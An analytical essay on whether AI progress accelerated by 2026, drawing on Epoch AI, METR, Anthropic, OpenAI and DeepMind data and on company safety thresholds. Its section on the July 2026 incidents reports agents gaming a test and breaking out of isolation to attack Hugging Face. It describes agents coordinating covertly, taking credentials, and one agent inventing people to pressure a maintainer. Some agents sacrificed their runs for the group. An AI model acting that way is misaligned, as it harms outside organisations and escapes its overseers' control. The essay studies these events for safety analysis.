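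*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, looked for a break by fitting eight curves to four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results that were not used to fit it. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep.

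Progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, probably because people changed how they trained and ran the models. This is a precedent for a real acceleration that can be explained without a feedback loop. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

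Whether a curve bends also depends on its scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same size anywhere on a thermometer. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a chart that counts doublings and a steepening curve on one that counts hours. Both charts are correct, but neither establishes how much better the AI has become, so any claim that AI has accelerated is a claim about a particular measure.

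Combining companies' results can also create a bend. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. As Anthropic's share rose, the total grew faster even if neither company did. A chart of the best AI score from any company can also bend when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower-improving one.

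### METR's time horizons

METR's test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and a task's length is the average time of those who succeed. Agents attempt every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length, and the 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve predicts those chances.

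METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

In the original paper on the method, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) updated the tasks in January and recalculated the trend.

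| Models released | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The shorter doubling times for recent models suggest that progress sped up. But the measured horizon also depends heavily on the tasks used. The table shows that changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models were the same.

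Measured progress also depends on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Fitting METR's type of curve to those two points gives a 90% horizon of about seven minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. The 99% figure is a long extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

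Reliability improved soon afterwards. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so part of the rise from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes may come from that change. Over longer periods, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so Opus 4.5's 80% horizon probably lagged only temporarily.

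The test is least informative about the newest models. In January it had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had already warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. The test's tasks were too easy to show whether progress broke sharply upwards in the summer of 2026.

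### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence about that period comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied the scores of unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

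The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a single scale. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can combine an easy test from 2023 with a hard one from 2026. A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the past year's progress matched that of the previous two years.

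That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

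The result also depends on a few models that outsiders cannot test. An earlier estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but they cover only a few months.

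#### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone could have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

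There are competing explanations. Naam writes that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR also says that Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, in which case part of the doubling was a return to a normal pace.

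METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, as they would if progress were compounding, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

#### What staff polls can show

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It said that people had put little effort into their answers and that a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

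People can misjudge even whether AI is helping them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a METR experiment from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to discount the polls. Measures of output can also mislead. Anthropic says its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

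Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the poll figure may still be about right. Overall capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and the chips for their experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

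The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the overall acceleration is 1.4, the same steps give a labour speed-up of only about three, before any allowance for harder ideas. The calculation assumes a doubling and works out what it would require of researchers, so it can't be evidence that the doubling happened.

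Even if AI speeds up Anthropic's work as much as METR thinks, the speed-up is not evidence that AI research can do without people. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That researcher still chooses what to work on, and the company still needs them. METR found that the speed-up at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting people. KSL quotes METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described "signs of life".

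#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show other companies how to go faster.

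That is a reasonable concern, but readers cannot see the main support for the conclusion. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions.

The access did reveal information that Anthropic had not published. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to the private version, it was also plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. The public statement was technically consistent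 with these numbers but sounded more reassuring.

### Google, OpenAI and ordinary work

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October 2026. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

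This is the most direct evidence against an industry-wide break, because DeepMind also used an index of capability and saw no change. However, DeepMind was reporting on itself, and its message soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. He may have used the term loosely, to mean only that AI helps to build its successors, which could be true even if the index showed no break. Even if DeepMind's progress has not sped up at all, Anthropic's could have.

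Naam questions what the benchmarks measure, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. In that work, agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are much longer, at roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times).

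METR's method explains part of the gap. The people it times have never seen the project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four. The messiness of real tasks could account for much of that. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

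The rate of growth matters more than the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is now, and faster progress on them might have little effect on ordinary research.

But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, METR's test cannot measure the newest models reliably, so the longer horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. Second, the tasks in real work change. As agents improve, a team that used to give them only routine repairs may start giving them whole experiments, and their success rate could fall as a result. A company could avoid this problem by repeating a fixed set of real tasks with every new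 model.

#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Progress can also be measured by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is low if it gives a high probability to what actually comes next. In the usual units, a model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.11. Loss can fall smoothly, without the jumps that all-or-nothing scoring produces.

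OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on its own code, which the models had not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would suggest a slowdown.

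This is strong evidence that something changed in how OpenAI trains its models, and it comes from a different company and measure than the Anthropic result. It does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast in general, because nobody knows how much useful ability a given fall in loss provides. The speed of the fall doesn't identify its cause either. Researchers might have found a few large improvements without much help from AI, in which case the loss would fall more slowly again once the company had used them. OpenAI's own post says an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

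### What would settle it

Progress on tasks that a computer can check has very probably sped up. Epoch AI's curves, METR's horizons and the Anthropic and OpenAI data all support this, and they have different weaknesses. DeepMind's steady index makes it doubtful that every leading company has sped up. The acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI is about a year old at most, so the public data can't yet distinguish a new, faster trend from compounding.

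Cotra thinks compounding is a reasonable default, and says a simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the returns to research staying high enough. METR's finding of no serious bottleneck covers only the next twelve months, and METR is not confident in it because its view changed several times with new information.

Another year of the same index would help a great deal in distinguishing a single doubling of the pace from compounding growth, provided that Anthropic kept the method fixed and added questions hard enough for the new models. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would have made about four years of progress at the old pace by October 2027, compared with nine in the compounding example. A gap that large would be visible even with noisy scores, although a deliberate slowdown in the meantime would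 hide it.

An experiment could identify the cause sooner. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest internal model and others the previous year's, keep their staff and computing power equal, and compare what they discover over several months. If the teams with the newer model made much faster progress, and the advantage grew with each generation of AI, that would be direct evidence of a feedback loop. The company would have to score the discoveries, because counting lines of code or asking the teams how productive they felt would repeat the problems of the earlier evidence.

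Neither test would show that AI research can continue without people. To show that, a company would have to test for Cotra's adequacy point directly, by leaving a group of agents alone with a research budget and checking whether they were still making progress after a few months.

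## Whether the agent incidents of 2026 were a crossing

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. Some people concluded that AI had crossed a threshold, and others that AI companies are careless about security.

### What happened

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed once they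 found a way to communicate.

OpenAI let two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

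Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking Hugging Face. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

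On 11 July the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers, and they took some private data and login credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July exposed them. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know about the message board.

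The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations while looking for a flag. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

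The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert.

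### A line passed, or poor engineering

The case that AI crossed a threshold rests mainly on the OpenAI incident. Amodei wrote that the agents "essentially acted as a fanatically devoted collective" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*). The evidence is that they went beyond their instructions and worked together for days before OpenAI noticed. The instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack anyway. One agent issued about a tenth of the work assignments on the board. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

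Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, called the incident "incompetence on both sides" and saw no sign of a singularity, Live Science reports. In his view, OpenAI had not properly isolated the test, a precaution that other institutions take routinely. He and his colleagues designed a system that lets the UK's National Health Service work on confidential data behind double firewalls. LeCun also blamed the sandboxes, as did Narayanan and Kapoor in part. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called the behaviour specification gaming. The term means scoring well on a test in a way that defeats its purpose, and he noted that researchers have documented such behaviour for years.

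OpenAI's own experiments support the engineering explanation. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, early detection is easier now that the company knows what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

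A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough at this scale. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something they should not, reducing that rate a hundredfold still leaves ten who would, and a single agent started the message board that the attackers used.

Crowcroft also understated what the agents did. He said they got no confidential data, but OpenAI and METR both report that the agents obtained private data. He compared the activity to amateurs running ready-made scripts. That fairly describes Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude used basic techniques, but OpenAI's agents found and combined several previously unknown software flaws.

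How well poor isolation explains the behaviour depends on the incident.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke through the isolation | A misconfiguration left it open | AISI allowed it |
| Limits in the instructions | Use only the specified weakness | None on where to look for the flag | None on deceiving people online |
| What agents wrote about their targets | Often that they were out of bounds | Mostly that they were part of a simulation | Unclear so far |

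This explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which made attacking whatever they found a reasonable way to do the task. Even so, the three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because it took a system date in 2026 as proof that somebody had set up a fake environment. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

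AISI's test gave the agents an ordinary internet connection, so they had no barrier to break through. Tighter limits on access could have blocked their actions, but the lack of such limits does not explain why an agent began trying to deceive people. AISI attributes the behavior to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

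Poor isolation explains how OpenAI's agents got out, but not why so many took part. OpenAI attributes their participation to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, probably because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks. This is still an engineering failure, but better isolation would only contain the behaviour. The company would also have to change what its training rewards, and it has no proven way to do this reliably.

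The two readings are therefore compatible. Badly built tests let the agents out, and the agents then did things no person had told them to do. Whether that crossed a threshold depends on which threshold one means.

### The five thresholds applied

The incidents clearly show independent action over many steps, which is the least demanding of the five. OpenAI's agents worked for days without human direction, changed their plans when something failed and divided up the work. When one agent was running out of budget, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its software. It couldn't get a phone number to register one, so it found a provider that did not ask for a phone number. But an agent can act independently for a long time without finishing a long task. METR did not see OpenAI's agents find a general way to fool the scorer,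 and the agents' efforts did not help them on the test.

It is harder to judge whether any agent formed its own end goal. Anthropic found no evidence of this in its incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task. In the OpenAI case, METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Both are means of passing the test. Breaking into Hugging Face was a sub-goal that no person assigned, much like the driverless taxi's choice of route.

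The best evidence of a new end goal is that some agents deliberately ended or endangered their own runs, and with them their chance of passing, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Many thought they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it to "sacrifice". A habit of teamwork carried over from training could explain this as well as a new end goal could. An agent that kept working for the group after passing its own test would be stronger evidence, but the incident could not have produced such a case because an agent's run ends when it submits an answer.

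METR's account of motives is also open to doubt because it relies partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators had Sol read most of the records because they were so long. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

None of the incidents shows an AI copying or sustaining itself against its operators' wishes. Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. After OpenAI erased the agents' first message board in early July, other agents soon built a new one, but OpenAI had started those agents as new runs. Some agents accepted the end of their runs for the sake of an experiment rather than trying to preserve themselves. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some reported the problem to the board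 and waited. Agents with administrator access to OpenAI's computers may have been in a better position to copy themselves, but their access is not evidence that they tried.

The incidents provide little evidence about automated AI research, because the agents were not building a successor. They did organise something like a research programme, with project leaders, volunteers and shared results, but their judgement about what to work on was poor. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. The group also made confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. The incidents did not cross the last threshold, survival without people, because every agent depended on computers and electricity that people supplied.

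People also regained control, so the incidents did not cross a point of no return. For a time, OpenAI's case did fit the United Nations panel's definition of loss of control, since the company could not reliably constrain its agents until it knew what they were doing. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the attackers, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack had lost most of its strength by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining attackers.

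### Two assessments from before July

Earlier in the year, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could escape supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made one robust against serious attempts to find and stop it, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

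The July attack nearly matched this description. OpenAI had started the agents' runs itself, but it had not permitted them to contact one another or carry out attacks. The incident makes the first part of METR's conclusion more convincing, since hundreds of agents did pursue a shared project without the company's knowledge. It is poor evidence on robustness, because the agents hardly tried to hide from people. They tampered with records mostly to fool a scorer they had imagined, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans.

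METR's assessment had limits. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions.

More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). As Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) summarises the report, the experts judged that current systems could not yet operate outside anyone's control by acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and pursuing unintended goals, but were improving at autonomous operation and long tasks. Some thought loss of control implausible, while others thought it likely enough to take seriously.

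That judgement is now partly out of date. In July, agents acquired resources by taking credentials and using other organisations' computers, and pursued sub-goals their developers had not intended. Nobody has reported that they resisted being shut down, but OpenAI did not discover what they were doing until 19 July, so for most of the incident it had not tried to stop them.

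## Rules that take effect at a threshold

Companies and governments have had to write rules for advanced AI while experts still disagree about whether and when it will cross an autonomy threshold. Many have settled on if-then commitments, which require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay training or release if those safeguards are not ready. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can sign the same commitment, because neither has to accept the other's date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements.

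OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the duties that followed included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. OpenAI then released the model. Reaching a capability threshold therefore changes what a company must do before going ahead, but it need not stop the company.

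### Choosing what to test for

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the ability that triggers the duty a tripwire. A good tripwire has to be connected to a plausible way of causing harm and should be an ability that might arrive fairly soon. Without safeguards, the ability should carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones at once. AI that is good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first cases.

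Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two hacking, and one mass persuasion. The sixth is AI that can do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at a similar total cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress compared with 2022–2024. Such a system could give a company the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. It would also be an early warning of automated research in other fields, because AI companies will probably automate their own research before anyone automates research on robots or weapons.

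The description of a tripwire should also be precise enough to guide a test. Karnofsky suggests designing a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could realistically run. For example, an AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making a biological weapon. Companies can also use tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the hard task requires. A model that fails an easier test would very probably fail the limit eval too, but a model that passes might still lack the dangerous ability. If a model passes even the limit eval, no harder test is practical, and the company should act as if the model may well have the ability.

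Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His AI research tripwire closely resembles the one Anthropic now uses.

Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold that comes before the rapid self-improvement described earlier. AI has reached it when a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software researchers and engineers. If the agents double every employee's productivity, giving them up would halve the company's research labour, as would laying off half the staff. AI therefore crosses the threshold when agents more than double productivity. This is a much lower standard than doubling the pace of AI progress, which Cotra estimates would take about ten times as much labour.

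By the time AI reaches this lower threshold, Clymer and colleagues want a company's staff to understand how it trains and tests its systems, even where AI did the work. The company should also be able to detect agents that use its computers for unauthorised projects. By the time AI can rapidly improve itself to catastrophic capabilities, the company should be telling its government promptly about new dangers, and its security should be able to stop both spies and AI systems from stealing its software.

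They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Each one is a deadline for having the safeguards ready, and most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare.

### Three companies and automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for automated AI research but define it differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold that a company can reach in two ways. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a High level and a Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for machine-learning research, which the table gives in the company's February 2025 wording.

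| | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress | Rating in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress is twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and likely to accelerate further | Met, based on expected future models |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | | GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly reached it |
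| OpenAI, Critical | An agent is better than human research scientists | For several months, a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Not reached, if the reported rating is right |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Progress is substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Gemini 4 Argon reportedly did not reach it |

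Much of the difference between Anthropic's rating and OpenAI's comes from their definitions. A company that had exactly doubled its rate of progress could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's High level requires only a very useful assistant, which may depend on a person for every decision. Google DeepMind's example of a twofold speed-up is close to Anthropic's standard, so the difference between those two ratings has more to do with the companies' progress. DeepMind said in October that its progress had not sped up significantly.

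OpenAI and DeepMind also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its progress with 2024, and DeepMind with 2020–2024. A company that improved unusually quickly in its baseline years will find it harder to double that pace, even if AI does as much of its research as it does at a company with a slower baseline.

#### How Anthropic reached its answer

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect is a ninefold increase, so doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. The company has to compare its progress both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

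The choice of baseline could change whether a threshold has been crossed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range extending well above and below two. If the baseline were instead the fastest sustained pace without much AI help, and that pace was 20% above the earlier average, the estimate would fall to about 1.6.

Cotra, quoted on thezvi, read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by 15 July, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards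 thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. On 10 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements are compatible because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic did not say that any current model could replace its researchers.

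#### What the threshold requires

Anthropic plans to take several measures once it meets the threshold, none of which halts development. It plans to keep complete logs of critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how Claude behaves, and regular reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

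Anthropic's recommendations for the industry as a whole are stricter, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under them, a developer should make a strong case that neither a thief backed by a major state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

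Anthropic's own plan for this threshold is fairly flexible. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a published roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

### Red lines

A red line is a stricter kind of threshold, because no safeguard makes crossing it acceptable. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists five red lines that a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. The first forbids AI systems to copy themselves, improve themselves or build new systems at least as capable as themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The other four forbid them to seek undue power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry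 out seriously harmful cyberattacks, or deceive designers or regulators about any of these abilities.

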